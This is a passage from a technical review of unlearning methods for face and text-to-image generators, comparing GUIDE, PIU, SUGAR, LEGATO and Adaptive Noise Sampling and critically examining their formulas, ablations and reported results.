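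In all of these tests, the new generator receives codes that the inversion network computes from photographs, and the unlearning does not change that network. None of the tests searches for a different code that would make the new generator generate the person again.

### Blended identities in a diffusion model

Arc2Face, a face generator built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, takes starting noise and an identity embedding as separate inputs. The embedding is a list of 512 numbers that a recognition network called ArcFace computes from a photograph. It replaces a name in a fixed prompt and determines who appears in the picture, while the noise affects the rest. The closest equivalent of GUIDE's neighbourhood is therefore a region of identity embeddings rather than of starting noise.

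PIU, the method of Cancino Estrada and colleagues, trains on such a region. It takes K embeddings c₁ to c_K from photographs of the person and blends them with random weights:

c_f = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K, where the weights are positive or zero and add up to one

Each blend lies between the person's real embeddings. The photographs therefore set the size of the region, so the method doesn't need a chosen radius as GUIDE does, and the region is less likely to include other people's faces. Cancino Estrada and colleagues report that the blends consistently generate the same person, which is more direct evidence for a connected region than a t-SNE plot. But the method needs several photographs, whereas GUIDE needs one, and it never trains on embeddings outside the range the photographs span.

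The replacement is another person, called the anchor, whose average embedding has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to that of the forgotten person. Like GUIDE, PIU aims past its replacement. With c_a as the anchor's embedding, the new model learns to predict this noise when it receives c_f:

ε(c_a) − η · [ε(c_f) − ε(c_a)]

Both predictions come from the frozen original model. With η = 0, the new model copies the anchor. A larger η also pushes the new model away from the forgotten person. A second loss keeps predictions for other people's embeddings unchanged.

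PIU builds its training examples from random Gaussian noise, where a normal diffusion model would use compressed photographs. The training formula mixes this with more Gaussian noise, so the network's input is pure noise at every timestep. Training therefore covers fresh starting noise well, but it never includes the almost finished pictures that the network receives in the late steps of generation.

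Cancino Estrada and colleagues removed 50 people, each in a separate run, and compared PIU with three other methods, which they adapted to Arc2Face. UCE is the editing method from the tests with new seeds, SISS removes training images, and WID removes identities without a loss term to protect other people. The scores are average similarities between the generated faces and the centre of the relevant person's real embeddings.

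| Method | Similarity, forgotten person | Similarity, other people |
|---|---|---|
| Original Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

PIU scored almost the same with a second recognition network, AdaFace. This matters because the model takes ArcFace embeddings as input, so a method could in principle fool ArcFace alone.

It is again unclear how much the blending contributes, because the main ablations vary the anchor, η, the weight on preservation and the set of layers to train, but never remove the blending. The SISS result suggests that blending isn't enough by itself, since the adapted version also treated the blended embeddings as material to forget and still left a similarity of 0.59. As with GUIDE, the choice of target had a large effect. In tests on ten people, similarity to the forgotten person was 0.56 with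 η = 0, 0.34 with η = 1 and 0.19 with η = 3, although η = 3 reduced image quality.

PIU tests nearby embeddings in one sense, because it trained on 65 per cent of each person's photographs and tested on the other 35 per cent. Each person had 15 photographs on average, so about five embeddings per person were unseen in training.

However, the way the researchers grouped the photographs makes these five fairly easy. The version of CelebA-HQ they used had no names, so they used a program to group pictures by their embeddings. A picture joined a group only if its similarity to another picture in the group was at least 0.65. Every test photograph therefore closely resembles at least one other picture of the person, often one used in training. A photograph in which the person looks very different may have ended up in another group, where the researchers would have counted it as someone else and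 might even have trained the model to preserve it.

The paper also gives a score that depends on individual images. It divides the share of images in which a classifier recognises other people correctly by the share in which it still recognises the forgotten person, after adding 0.01 to the latter. Complete removal with perfect retention scores 100, but recognising the forgotten person in one of 25 test images lowers this to 20. PIU's published score is 89. If that is a mean over the 50 people and retention was nearly perfect, about seven of them could still have been recognisable in at least one image, which would matter more to them than the average similarity.

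In *Black Hole-Driven Identity Absorbing in Diffusion Models*, Shaheryar, Lee and Jung (2025) define a region in a different space, the activations at the narrowest layer of the denoising network, often called the h-space. Small changes there can alter the meaning of a picture, much as changes to w do in a GAN. Their method, BIA, treats the person to be forgotten as a region that other content should absorb, and the paper's supplement includes an empirical check of how BIA draws the region's boundary. These activations arise during denoising, so a distance in h-space is not a distance between starting codes.

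Neither GUIDE nor PIU includes a test that directly varies the distance from the forgotten person, though identity embeddings would make one easy. ArcFace compares faces by the angle between their embeddings, and an anchor with a similarity of 0.2 lies about 78 degrees from the forgotten person. A tester could rotate an embedding away from the person in steps of a few degrees, towards the anchor and towards many other people, and generate images with fresh noise at each step. Running the original model on the same embeddings would show where the person's region normally ends. If the unlearned model still produced a face matching the person inside that region, that would be a failure at a known distance.

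## Protecting other content in the same region

Some of the codes around a forgotten one generate other people's faces, so training on the whole neighbourhood overwrites those faces too. Suppose that, on a straight line through person A's code, A's face continues for 25 units in one direction but changes to person B's after 10 units in the other. Forgetting within a radius of 10 leaves A intact between 10 and 25 units in the first direction. A radius of 25 removes A from the whole line, along with 15 units of B.

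A better-shaped region would help, but the generator also needs room to change from the substitute back to the old pictures. Suppose it makes substitutes up to a distance r from the forgotten code and leaves everything beyond a distance R unchanged. If the substitute at r differs by D from the old picture at R, and the generator's output changes by at most L per unit of code, then

R − r ≥ D / L

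With D = 6 and L = 0.5, the transition is at least 12 units wide, so forgetting the concept out to a distance of 15 disturbs codes out to at least 27. A generator with a larger L can make the transition narrower, but its images then change more with each small step in the latent code.

*Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning* relies on this continuity. The method inverts an unwanted training image to an approximate code z₀ and trains the generator to make a substitute there. The image's true code lies slightly to one side, and continuity carries the change across to it. The change also reaches the codes of images that should stay, so the substitute should come from a code close to z₀. One option moves only part of the way to the average code z̄:

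ẑ = λ · z₀ + (1 − λ) · z̄

With λ = 0, the substitute is the average picture. The experiments give mixed support for staying close. In a StyleGAN2 trained on small photographs of objects, the researchers removed 256 images without using any of the other training images. FID rose from 5.5 to 11.5 with the partial move and to 20.0 with the average. When they removed 1,024 images, the average did better, with an FID of 8.3 compared with 10.1 for the partial move.

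### A learned substitute for each person

SUGAR works on EG3D, like GUIDE, but trains a small network T to choose each person's substitute. As in GUIDE, w_u is the forgotten code and w̄ the average:

w_t = w̄ − d · T(w_u − w̄) / ‖T(w_u − w̄)‖

Without T, this is GUIDE's formula, which always puts the target on the opposite side of the average. With T, the target can lie in any direction from the average, so it can be much closer to the forgotten code. For a person 50 units from the average, GUIDE's target is 80 units from the forgotten code. SUGAR uses d = 25, so its target is between 25 and 75 units away.

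To train T, *SUGAR* compares what the original generator makes from w_u and from w_t, and minimises

λ₁ · (feature difference) − λ₂ · (perceptual difference) − λ₃ · (identity difference)

The terms with minus signs push T toward a face that looks like someone else, while the first term keeps the generator's intermediate features similar. Without the first term, the substitutes collapsed into unrealistic patterns.

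The generator then learns to make the substitute from the forgotten code. The neighbour-remapping loss does the same for a nearby code w_n, which GUIDE's rule places up to 15 units away:

forget(w_u) = map(w_u, w_t) + 0.1 · map(w_n, w_nt)

Here, "map" denotes GUIDE's local loss. GUIDE shifts a neighbouring code and its target by the same step, whereas SUGAR computes the neighbour's target, w_nt, by passing the neighbour through T. If T is smooth, neighbouring codes should get similar substitutes, but no term in T's training loss enforces smoothness.

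### Probe codes and elastic weight consolidation

SUGAR protects other faces through the generator's weights. Around each forgotten code, it places a probe code at a fixed distance in a random direction u of length one:

w_p = w_u + 30 · u

It then applies elastic weight consolidation, a technique that helps networks learn new tasks without losing old ones. The technique estimates how much each weight matters for the old behaviour and makes important weights expensive to change. The usual estimate is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predicted probabilities are to a small change in a weight. It equals the average squared gradient of the log-probability. SUGAR substitutes the gradient of a loss ℓ, computed on the probes with the original weights θ*:

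F_i = mean over probes of (∂ℓ/∂θ_i)²

penalty = ½ · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

If one weight has F = 100 and another has F = 1, moving each by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty for the first and 0.005 for the second. The program computes F once and never regenerates the probes' pictures. When the researchers removed 50 people from the model, this preparation took 0.3 minutes out of about 240, while GUIDE took 360 minutes in total.

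As printed, the formula makes the penalty zero. The loss ℓ compares the new generator with the original at the same probe. At the original weights the two are identical, so ℓ is at its minimum and every gradient is zero. The researchers' code presumably computes something else. In a table in the supplement to *SUGAR*, FID for retained faces falls steadily from 103.6 to 92.6 as a weight rises from 0 to 400. The weight's label is ambiguous, but its values suggest that it belongs to this penalty.

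SUGAR remaps neighbours within 15 units of the forgotten code and protects probes exactly 30 units from it. Neither rule covers the space between. When SUGAR removes many people, a probe for one person can fall in the remapped region of another whose code is 15 to 45 units away. Removal and protection also conflict when SUGAR removes only one person, because the same weights generate the images in both regions. A large F_i keeps a weight from changing even if removal requires it to change.

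The probes also represent other people poorly. Each code here is a 14 × 512 array, or 7,168 numbers. If the random direction covers the whole array, a step of 30 typically moves the code only 0.35 units towards or away from any given face. A remapped neighbour moves its full step towards another face, 7.5 units on average, so the forgetting loss uses codes that lie further towards real people than the probes do.

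Visible damage extends beyond both radii. The supplement to *SUGAR* shows faces generated from codes 35 to 65 units from a forgotten code. Under both GUIDE and SUGAR, the faces at 35 and 40 units shift towards the replacement, while those farther out hardly change. These are only example pictures, but they are consistent with a gradual transition between the replacement and the original.

### Removing up to 200 people

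*SUGAR* measures ID for forgotten people and for everyone else, whose ID should stay near 1, the value for an unchanged picture. The first five rows of the table are for FFHQ faces, and the last two come from a separate large-scale test.

| People removed | Forgotten, GUIDE | Forgotten, SUGAR | Others, GUIDE | Others, SUGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
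| 10 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 50 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

GUIDE's low scores for forgotten people are weak evidence of selective forgetting when other people's scores are almost as low. With 50 people removed, it has in effect changed every face. SUGAR forgets less and preserves other people's faces better, but it still changes them substantially. Removing one person lowers other people's similarity to 0.57, and with 200 removed, the gap between forgotten and retained faces is only 0.13.

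About 60 participants saw a photograph and tried to find the same person among five candidates, one of them generated from the photograph's latent code. For retained people, they picked the generated face 86 per cent of the time with SUGAR and 1.9 per cent with GUIDE. For forgotten people, 80 to 100 per cent of participants failed to make the match with either method.

The claimed retention gain of "up to 700%" is the average relative increase over GUIDE in other people's similarity. The published scores for FFHQ give gains of 74, 146, 135, 293 and 3,016 per cent for the five group sizes, an average of about 733. The last gain is so large because GUIDE's score with 50 people removed is only 0.0115, with a spread of 0.0112. Without it, the average is 162 per cent. The results table lists the 732 per cent gain under CelebA-HQ, but the scores for that dataset give an average gain of 96 per cent,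 so the two entries seem to have been swapped.

The GUIDE baseline is uncertain too. Chen and colleagues also ran GUIDE on single FFHQ faces and measured a similarity of 0.06 for the forgotten person, compared with 0.28 in the table above. Seo and colleagues designed GUIDE to remove one person, so any test with more people requires extending their method.

Requests to remove people may also arrive one after another. The supplement to *SUGAR* reports four successive rounds of removal, with two people in each. With GUIDE, identity similarity for the people not removed fell from 0.33 after the first round to 0.22 after the last, while with SUGAR it rose from 0.57 to 0.62. But SUGAR's FID rose from 68 to 100 over the same rounds, so its images got worse overall even though the other identities stayed stable.

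Edited photographs can be used to test codes near the forgotten ones. After SUGAR removed five people, similarity was 0.30 for their original photographs, 0.28 with glasses added and 0.34 with tattoos added. Removal therefore held about equally well for these edits, but they cover very few directions in the latent space.

### How much each part of SUGAR contributes

The same supplement gives results for versions of the method that each leave out one part. In the version without learned substitutes, forgotten people map to the average face.

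| Version | ID, forgotten | ID, others | FID, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SUGAR | 0.351 | 0.590 | 101.4 |
| No neighbour-remapping loss | 0.364 | 0.576 | 95.8 |
| No elastic weight consolidation | 0.349 | 0.581 | 107.5 |
| No learned substitutes | 0.050 | 0.324 | 143.4 |
| GUIDE | 0.038 | 0.341 | 145.6 |

The learned substitutes account for nearly all of the retention of other faces. The supplement describes them as the most critical part for erasing identities, but measured forgetting is much stronger without them. A substitute that resembles the original face requires a smaller change to the generator, which better preserves other faces but also leaves more of the face meant to be forgotten.

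Elastic weight consolidation raises similarity for other people by 0.009 and lowers their FID by 6. Neighbour remapping has a similarly small effect. In a test, raising its weight from 0.001 to 10 increased similarity from 0.33 to 0.40 for forgotten people and from 0.68 to 0.71 for other people. A loss that widened the forgotten region should instead lower both. Perhaps a large weight shifts training away from the forgotten code, which is where the test measures similarity.

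### Small adapters on a frozen generator

LEGATO keeps GUIDE's targets, its neighbours within 15 units and its retention loss, but changes which weights training can alter. Chen and colleagues freeze the generator and insert a small trainable adapter after each resolution stage. Each adapter is a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, in which a network f gives the rate at which the features h change. The program follows the equation in four steps:

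h_(k+1) = h_k + 0.4 · f(h_k, t_k)

Before training, f outputs zero, so the adapters change nothing. A trajectory consistency loss then discourages sudden changes along the path:

Σ ‖f(h_(k+1), t_(k+1)) − f(h_k, t_k)‖²

This loss is zero when every step has the same direction and length. It compares successive steps for a single code, so it doesn't require neighbouring codes to behave alike.

In the comparison on CelebA-HQ, LoRA refers to a version whose small adapters use ordinary layers instead of a differential equation. SalUn, RG and DoCo are unlearning methods that the researchers adapted to this task.

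| Method | ID, other photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.23 | 7.44 |
| SalUn | 0.19 | 7.55 |
| RG | 0.20 | 6.90 |
| DoCo | 0.16 | 11.19 |
| LoRA | 0.16 | 7.08 |
| LEGATO | 0.18 | 6.09 |

LEGATO trains 1.51 million parameters, 95 per cent fewer than GUIDE's 28.2 million. The LoRA version trains just as few and forgets slightly more, so the reduction comes from using small adapters and does not depend on the differential equation. Without the consistency loss, LEGATO has a similarity score of 0.16 and an FID of 6.88, almost the same as LoRA. Adding the loss improves FID by 0.79 but raises similarity by 0.02, so the model retains other content better and forgets the target slightly less.

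Freezing the generator doesn't by itself protect other faces, because the features from every latent code pass through the adapters. It also means that anyone with the model's files can leave out the adapters and recover the original generator, which can still produce the forgotten person.

Chen and colleagues also varied the numbers of neighbours and retained codes in each training step, which shows the conflict between forgetting and retention more directly.

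| Neighbours per step | Retained codes per step | ID, other photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 6.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.18 | 6.09 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.16 | 7.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 9.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.21 | 5.42 |

Increasing the number of neighbours from two to four worsens FID by 1.67 points and improves forgetting by only 0.02. Doubling the number of retained codes improves FID but makes the person partly recognisable again. The maximum step stayed at 15 throughout, so these results show the effect of training more on the same region and don't test a wider one.

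Chen and colleagues present the solver's step size as a way to control the strength of forgetting. In their tests, similarity stayed at 0.18 for step sizes from 0.1 to 0.6. It fell to 0.15 at a step size of 1.0, where FID rose to 7.59.

Under LEGATO's smoothness theorem, an adapter's output features vary smoothly with its input features and weights. An adapter with f = 0 satisfies the theorem but does not remove anyone from the model's outputs. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the unlearned person stays absent at nearby codes or that other people stay intact.

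Another theorem states that several people can be removed without conflict, but it assumes most of what it needs to show. It requires that each identity has its own separate region and that the adapters change nothing outside the regions of forgotten people. If the second assumption held in practice, faces outside those regions would be identical before and after unlearning, but an FID of about 6 suggests that they are not.

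In practice, LEGATO did better than GUIDE when several people were removed. With two and three people removed, its similarity on other photographs was 0.19 and 0.20, compared with 0.42 and 0.47 for GUIDE, and its FID stayed near 6.3. Three people are too few to show whether LEGATO would scale as far as SUGAR. The FID values can't show this either, because LEGATO's compare the generator's output before and after unlearning, while SUGAR's come from sets of retained faces.

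### Related concepts in multimodal language models

The same conflict appears in models that answer questions about pictures. In *SGPVT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such models forget a person or character and then tested them on related ones, such as family members. After a model forgot Joe Biden, its accuracy fell more on subjects whose image embeddings were closer to his. Nancy Pelosi and Donald Trump were among the closest subjects, and Hello Kitty was among the most distant.

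To limit the damage, Li and colleagues perturb the visual tokens, the vectors that represent parts of a picture inside the model. They pick the tokens most relevant to the target's name and rotate each one in a random direction:

v′ = v · cos θ + n · sin θ

Here v is the token scaled to unit length, and n is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. During training, the angle θ varies from the typical angle between unrelated pictures down to almost zero. The model learns to match its original outputs on the rotated tokens, while a separate loss removes the target on the unrotated ones. The method therefore protects the area close to the target, which GUIDE and SUGAR overwrite.

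The gains are modest. In a model with seven billion parameters, forgetting Harry Potter reduced accuracy on related concepts from 97.9 to 34.5 per cent, compared with 27.2 per cent for the best competing method. For Biden, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 75.5 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for the best competing method. The random directions may partly explain the modest gains, as they may for SUGAR's probes, because turning Biden's tokens at random is unlikely to produce Pelosi's.

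## Aiming training at the noise that still produces the concept

GUIDE and its successors train in a region fixed in advance, within a set distance of a known code. Text-to-image models have no such known code to train around, because the starting noises that still produce a concept may lie anywhere in the prior. Komaei Koma and colleagues therefore use Adaptive Noise Sampling, their name for generating pictures throughout training, checking them for the concept, and training mainly on the noises that still produce it.

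### Updates spent on safe noise

A model learns to make images over a very long training run, so randomly drawn noise covers the prior reasonably well. Unlearning gets only a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and each one can damage content that should stay. Komaei Koma and colleagues argue that drawing noise at random wastes many of these updates on noise that is already safe and misses noise that still triggers the concept.

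Training on random draws becomes more wasteful as unlearning succeeds. Little is wasted at the start, because the original model produces nudity from most draws. Once ESD has reduced the failure rate to about 13 per cent, a batch of four draws contains no failing image 58 per cent of the time, and a batch of 20 contains none only 6.5 per cent of the time, assuming every prompt fails at the average rate.

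Training on safe noise, which does not produce the concept, may also do harm. As given in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), ESD's loss compares noise predictions for the forbidden prompt with a target that points away from the concept. The loss includes no test of whether the image shows the concept, so training on safe noise still changes the weights.

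### One training step

Each step of Adaptive Noise Sampling runs as follows.

1. The program picks a forbidden prompt and draws 20 starting noises from the Gaussian.
2. The current model generates a finished image from each.
3. A frozen classifier, which training never changes, gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for the concept.
4. The program divides each score by the batch's mean score plus a small constant γ, usually 0.0001. The result is the image's weight.
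5. It keeps the four images with the largest weights, adds fresh noise to them at random timesteps, and computes the forgetting loss on each. It multiplies each loss by the image's weight and updates the model.

The new procedure uses the forgetting loss from an existing method, such as ESD, without changing it. The program treats the weights as constants, so it does not need to compute gradients through the classifier or the chain of denoising steps.

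Suppose a smaller batch has five images with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.32, and the weights are about 2.81, 1.87, 0.31, 0 and 0. The image with the clearest nudity counts nine times as much as the doubtful one, and the two clean images don't count. If the program kept only the top two images, it would discard about 6 per cent of the total weight.

The constant γ prevents a division by zero when the concept has gone. It also shrinks the weights at that point. If every score is 0.00001, each weight is about 0.09, whereas without γ it would be 1. Across a whole batch with mean score Ẑ, the average weight is

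Ẑ / (Ẑ + γ)

so forgetting fades out only when the mean score falls to about 0.0001 or lower. Before that, the division can amplify trivial scores. If one image in 20 scores 0.01 and the rest score zero, that image gets a weight of nearly 17, though the classifier is almost certain that it is clean.

The optimiser also weakens the fading. Komaei Koma and colleagues point out that optimisers such as Adam rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a change that scales all the loss weights equally. In methods with a retention loss, small weights would then matter mainly by shifting the balance towards that loss.

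### The distribution behind the weights

The weights follow from a change in what training averages over. Let p(z) be the Gaussian density of the starting noise z, and let A(z, c) be the classifier's score for the image that the current model makes from z and prompt c. Komaei Koma and colleagues define a "tilted" distribution that favours noise with high scores:

U(z | c) = p(z) · A(z, c) / Z(c)

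Here Z(c) is the average score over all noise drawn from the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

If the classifier returned only 0 or 1, Z would be the prompt's failure rate, and U would be the prior restricted to noise that fails. The ordinary training objective splits in the same way:

ordinary average = Z · (mean loss on failing noise) + (1 − Z) · (mean loss on safe noise)

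If 5 per cent of noise samples still produce the concept, they contribute only 5 per cent of the ordinary average, whereas the average under the tilted distribution includes only those samples, however rare they are.

Nobody can draw from U directly, because it depends on the output of the whole model and changes with every update. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from the prior and correcting with a weight. Since U(z | c) / p(z) equals A(z, c) / Z(c),

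[mean of loss(z) for z from U] = [mean of A(z, c) / Z(c) · loss(z) for z from the prior]

The program estimates Z(c) by the batch mean Ẑ, which gives the weights in the example.

The identity reweights the draws, but they all still come from the Gaussian. If one noise sample in a thousand still produces the concept for some prompt, only about 2 per cent of batches of 20 will contain such a sample. In the other batches, the weights reflect only the classifier's errors and its weak responses to images without the concept.

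### Fewer failures on nudity

Komaei Koma and colleagues added the procedure to four methods and repeated their test of 200 prompts with 20 seeds each. The first two columns of numbers show failures out of 4,000 images.

| Method | Failures, standard | Failures, adaptive | Re-emergence, standard | Re-emergence, adaptive | FID, standard | FID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 | 201 | 7% | 2% | 18.49 | 18.32 |
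| ACE | 491 | 60 | 4% | 0.5% | 18.45 | 18.97 |
| EAP | 1,142 | 638 | 25% | 10% | 16.70 | 17.75 |
| RECELER | 693 | 326 | 12% | 6% | 18.66 | 17.27 |

Re-emergence fell by a mean of 67.2 per cent across the four methods, but the relative reductions ranged from 50 per cent for RECELER to 87.5 per cent for ACE, so the mean describes none of them well. ACE now fails on 1.5 per cent of images, but EAP still fails on 16 per cent. Image quality got slightly worse for ACE and EAP and better for the other two.

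Training used NudeNet to score images, but the table uses Open-NSFW2 because a model can learn to fool the classifier that guides its training. The size of the improvement depends considerably on which classifier or person judges the images, so the next table adds human labels.

| Method | Reduction, NudeNet | Reduction, Open-NSFW2 | Reduction, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 56% | 61% | 89% |
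| ACE | 92% | 88% | 95% |
| EAP | 30% | 44% | 50% |
| RECELER | 59% | 53% | 34% |

For three methods, the improvement was larger when judged by people than by either classifier, which is good evidence that the models weren't merely learning to evade NudeNet. The exception is RECELER. After adaptive training, people still found nudity in 21.8 per cent of its images, while Open-NSFW2 detected it in 8.2 per cent and NudeNet in 2.6 per cent. One would expect that ordering if part of RECELER's gain came from images that show nudity in a form the classifiers miss.

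The adapted models also better resist some attacks on the prompt. The success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the model's weights to search for a prompt, fell from 76 to 23 per cent against ESD and from 19 to 12 per cent against RECELER. Ring-A-Bell builds its prompts without access to the weights, and its success rate against ESD fell only from 46 to 36 per cent. Neither attack searches for starting noise, so these results don't measure the adapted models' resistance to inversion.

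### Objects, styles and newer models

The result is different for objects because the standard methods had already removed them almost completely. One classifier, InceptionV3, guided training, and another, ResNet-50, measured how often the erased object and the other nine objects were recognisable.

| Method | Erased object, standard | Erased object, adaptive | Other objects, standard | Other objects, adaptive |
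|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1.2% | 1.0% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| RECELER | 0.1% | 0.7% | 72.5% | 79.9% |
| ACE | 1.0% | 1.3% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| EAP | 0.0% | 1.1% | 75.6% | 76.8% |

Retention improved for all four methods, most clearly for RECELER, but the erased object appeared slightly more often for three of them. Much of this increase came from churches, which rose from 0.4 to 4.4 per cent for RECELER and from 1.8 to 5.4 per cent for ACE. Golf balls, previously ACE's worst case, fell from 8.0 to 2.0 per cent. With a smaller guiding classifier, MobileNetV2, the erased object appeared more often for all four methods, and only RECELER kept its gain in retention.

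The weighting formula would predict this. If an object appears in 1 per cent of images, a batch of 20 contains it only 18 per cent of the time, so small differences between the scores of clean images determine most updates.

The paper also reports gains on ten artistic styles, but they are oddly uniform. Adaptive sampling raised EAP's accuracy on retained styles by exactly 2.12 percentage points for nine of the ten erased styles and by 2.16 for the tenth. ESD's gain was 2.51 points for nine styles and 2.55 for the tenth, and one of RECELER's two retention scores rose by 2.06 points for all ten. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across styles. However, gains from separate training runs would almost never agree to a hundredth of a point, so these results are weak evidence without an explanation of how they arose.

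The benefit varied on other generators. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, failures in 4,000 images fell from 673 to 250 for ESD and from 1,413 to 985 for EAP. The reductions were smaller on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 [dev], which use transformers instead of the older kind of denoising network. Failures fell from 1,245 to 938 for DUO on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 1,002 to 703 for EraseAnything on FLUX. Only one unlearning method was tested on each of these two models, so it isn't clear whether the newer architecture or the method limits the gain.

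### How much the search contributes

If the diagnosis is right, searching through 20 noises should matter a lot. An ablation varied the number of candidate noises and how many of them the program keeps for the update. The table gives the number of failures in 4,000 images.

| Candidates | Kept | ACE | ESD | EAP | RECELER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 491 | 510 | 1,142 | 693 |
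| 4 | 1 | 119 | 265 | 820 | 441 |
| 4 | 4 | 95 | 238 | 762 | 390 |
| 20 | 1 | 104 | 240 | 770 | 405 |
| 20 | 4 | 60 | 201 | 638 | 326 |
| 20 | 8 | 54 | 192 | 602 | 310 |
| 40 | 8 | 52 | 178 | 595 | 292 |

When there are only four candidates and all four are kept, the program weights the losses but does no selection. This version still achieves between 75 and 92 per cent of the full method's improvement, depending on the unlearning method. Searching a larger pool helps, but most of the benefit does not depend on it.

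Weighting may explain the improvement, but the adaptive runs are also shorter. Standard ACE and EAP train for 2,000 steps, while the adaptive versions stop after 500 and 300, respectively. If the standard runs use four noises per step, which the paper treats as the usual batch size, each draws 8,000 in total. Adaptive ACE draws 10,000 and adaptive EAP only 6,000, so in that case EAP improved with fewer samples from the prior. Fewer updates could also explain some of the better retention. The paper lacks a control that draws four noises per step, weights them equally and stops at the same step as the adaptive run.

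The ablation also gives reason to question keeping only the top four of 20 draws. Importance sampling gives a sound estimate of the tilted objective when every weighted draw contributes. Discarding 16 draws biases the estimate towards the noise with the highest scores. Komaei Koma and colleagues reply that the discarded weights are close to zero, since only a few draws trigger the concept. This is plausible late in training, because a model that fails 13 per cent of the time yields two or three failures in 20 draws. But early in training, most images still show nudity, and the discarded draws account for most of the total weight. Keeping eight draws instead of four gave fewer failures for every method, so the discarded draws evidently contain useful information.

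Generating the candidates is slow. Scoring 20 takes 44 seconds per step on an A100 graphics card, compared with 9 seconds for four. ACE's total training time rose from 4 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 20 minutes, of which the scan takes about 6 hours. EAP's rose less, from 3 hours 22 minutes to 4 hours 15 minutes. Memory use hardly changed, because the program computes gradients only for the images it keeps. Someone with limited computing time could use four candidates and still get most of the improvement.

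A scan might need less compute if it predicted the score before an image is finished. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the finished image's score from a partly denoised one. The critic keeps learning as the generator changes. That method uses the predictions to guide the generator's updates, but a similar critic could, after a few denoising steps, discard noise that is unlikely to produce the concept.

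### Noise that the classifier or the draws miss

The classifier determines which noise the training targets, so Komaei Koma and colleagues tested the effect of a worse classifier. They added Gaussian noise to the generated images before the classifier, NudeNet, scored them. At the highest noise level, NudeNet's average confidence on a set of test images fell from 0.77 to 0.25.

| Method | Standard training | Adaptive, clean images | Adaptive, most noise |
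|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 | 201 | 308 |
| ACE | 491 | 60 | 254 |
| EAP | 1,142 | 638 | 883 |
| RECELER | 693 | 326 | 433 |

Even with the weakest guidance, every method failed less often than with standard training. Replacing NudeNet with CLIP, a general model that compares images with text, increased failures only slightly, to 210 for ESD and 78 for ACE.

This test is easier to pass than the fall in confidence suggests. The weights divide each score by the batch mean, so they would hardly change if the added noise cut every score by two thirds. It matters more that the classifier still ranks the images correctly. A classifier that consistently misses one kind of nudity would be much worse, because those images would get a weight of zero in every batch. NudeNet seems to have such gaps, since people flagged far more of standard ESD's images than NudeNet did.

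The theoretical argument also has a gap. The paper states that the average score Z(c) tends to zero as training continues, and cites the bounded convergence theorem. That theorem guarantees this if the score tends to zero at almost every noise, but it doesn't show that the score tends to zero at any noise, which is what unlearning is supposed to achieve. In the experiments, the batch average fell steadily, but the trained models still failed on between 1.5 and 16 per cent of images.

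Training is likely to miss very rare failures when it samples noise. A run of 500 steps with 20 draws each samples 10,000 noises. If one noise in a million produces the concept, the chance of drawing at least one is about 1 per cent. Training on other noise may still remove such a failure, because the same weights process all noise, but the procedure does not guarantee this. Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge that rare triggers may go unobserved and do not claim worst-case removal.

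### Regions defined by the generator's output

Adaptive Noise Sampling defines the region to forget as whatever noise currently produces a picture of the concept, without specifying where in code space the concept lies. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, used the same kind of definition for GANs, with a checking program or a classifier to mark unwanted outputs.

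Removing training data is not enough to stop a model from producing what was removed. Suppose the data follow a standard bell curve, and a simple model learns only their mean and spread. We delete every value beyond 1.5 on either side and fit the model again. With plenty of data, about 13 per cent of the first model's output lies beyond 1.5. For the second model it is still about 4 per cent, because a bell curve always has tails. A definition of unlearning based on outputs counts those values as failures, wherever they came from.

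In each round, one of Kong and Chaudhuri's algorithms draws a batch from the generator, checks every sample, and adds the bad ones to a growing collection. The generator then trains against a discriminator that treats the whole collection as fake. Kong and Chaudhuri expect the easy cases to disappear first, so that later rounds concentrate on hard ones, but their proof that failures vanish covers only a much simplified system. The collection keeps old failures in training, whereas Adaptive Noise Sampling draws new noise at every step and keeps no such record, so noise that stopped producing the concept early could produce it again later undetected.

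Choi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, apply an output-based definition to one-step generators. These turn noise into a picture in a single pass, so methods that adjust intermediate denoising steps don't carry over to them. The researchers run 512 pictures of the class to be forgotten through an image-recognition network and average the resulting features. The average serves as an anchor. During training, a generated picture is in the forget region if its features lie within a cosine distance m of the anchor. With d as that distance, G₀ as the old generator and G as the new one, each code z has the cost

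cost(z) = λ · (m − d) if d < m, and τ · ‖G(z) − G₀(z)‖² otherwise

The first case pushes the picture away from the anchor, and the second keeps it close to what the old generator made. All codes come from the ordinary prior. The program checks each picture afresh, so the set of codes it treats as forbidden changes as the generator changes. GUIDE instead uses a fixed radius of 15, regardless of what the pictures show.

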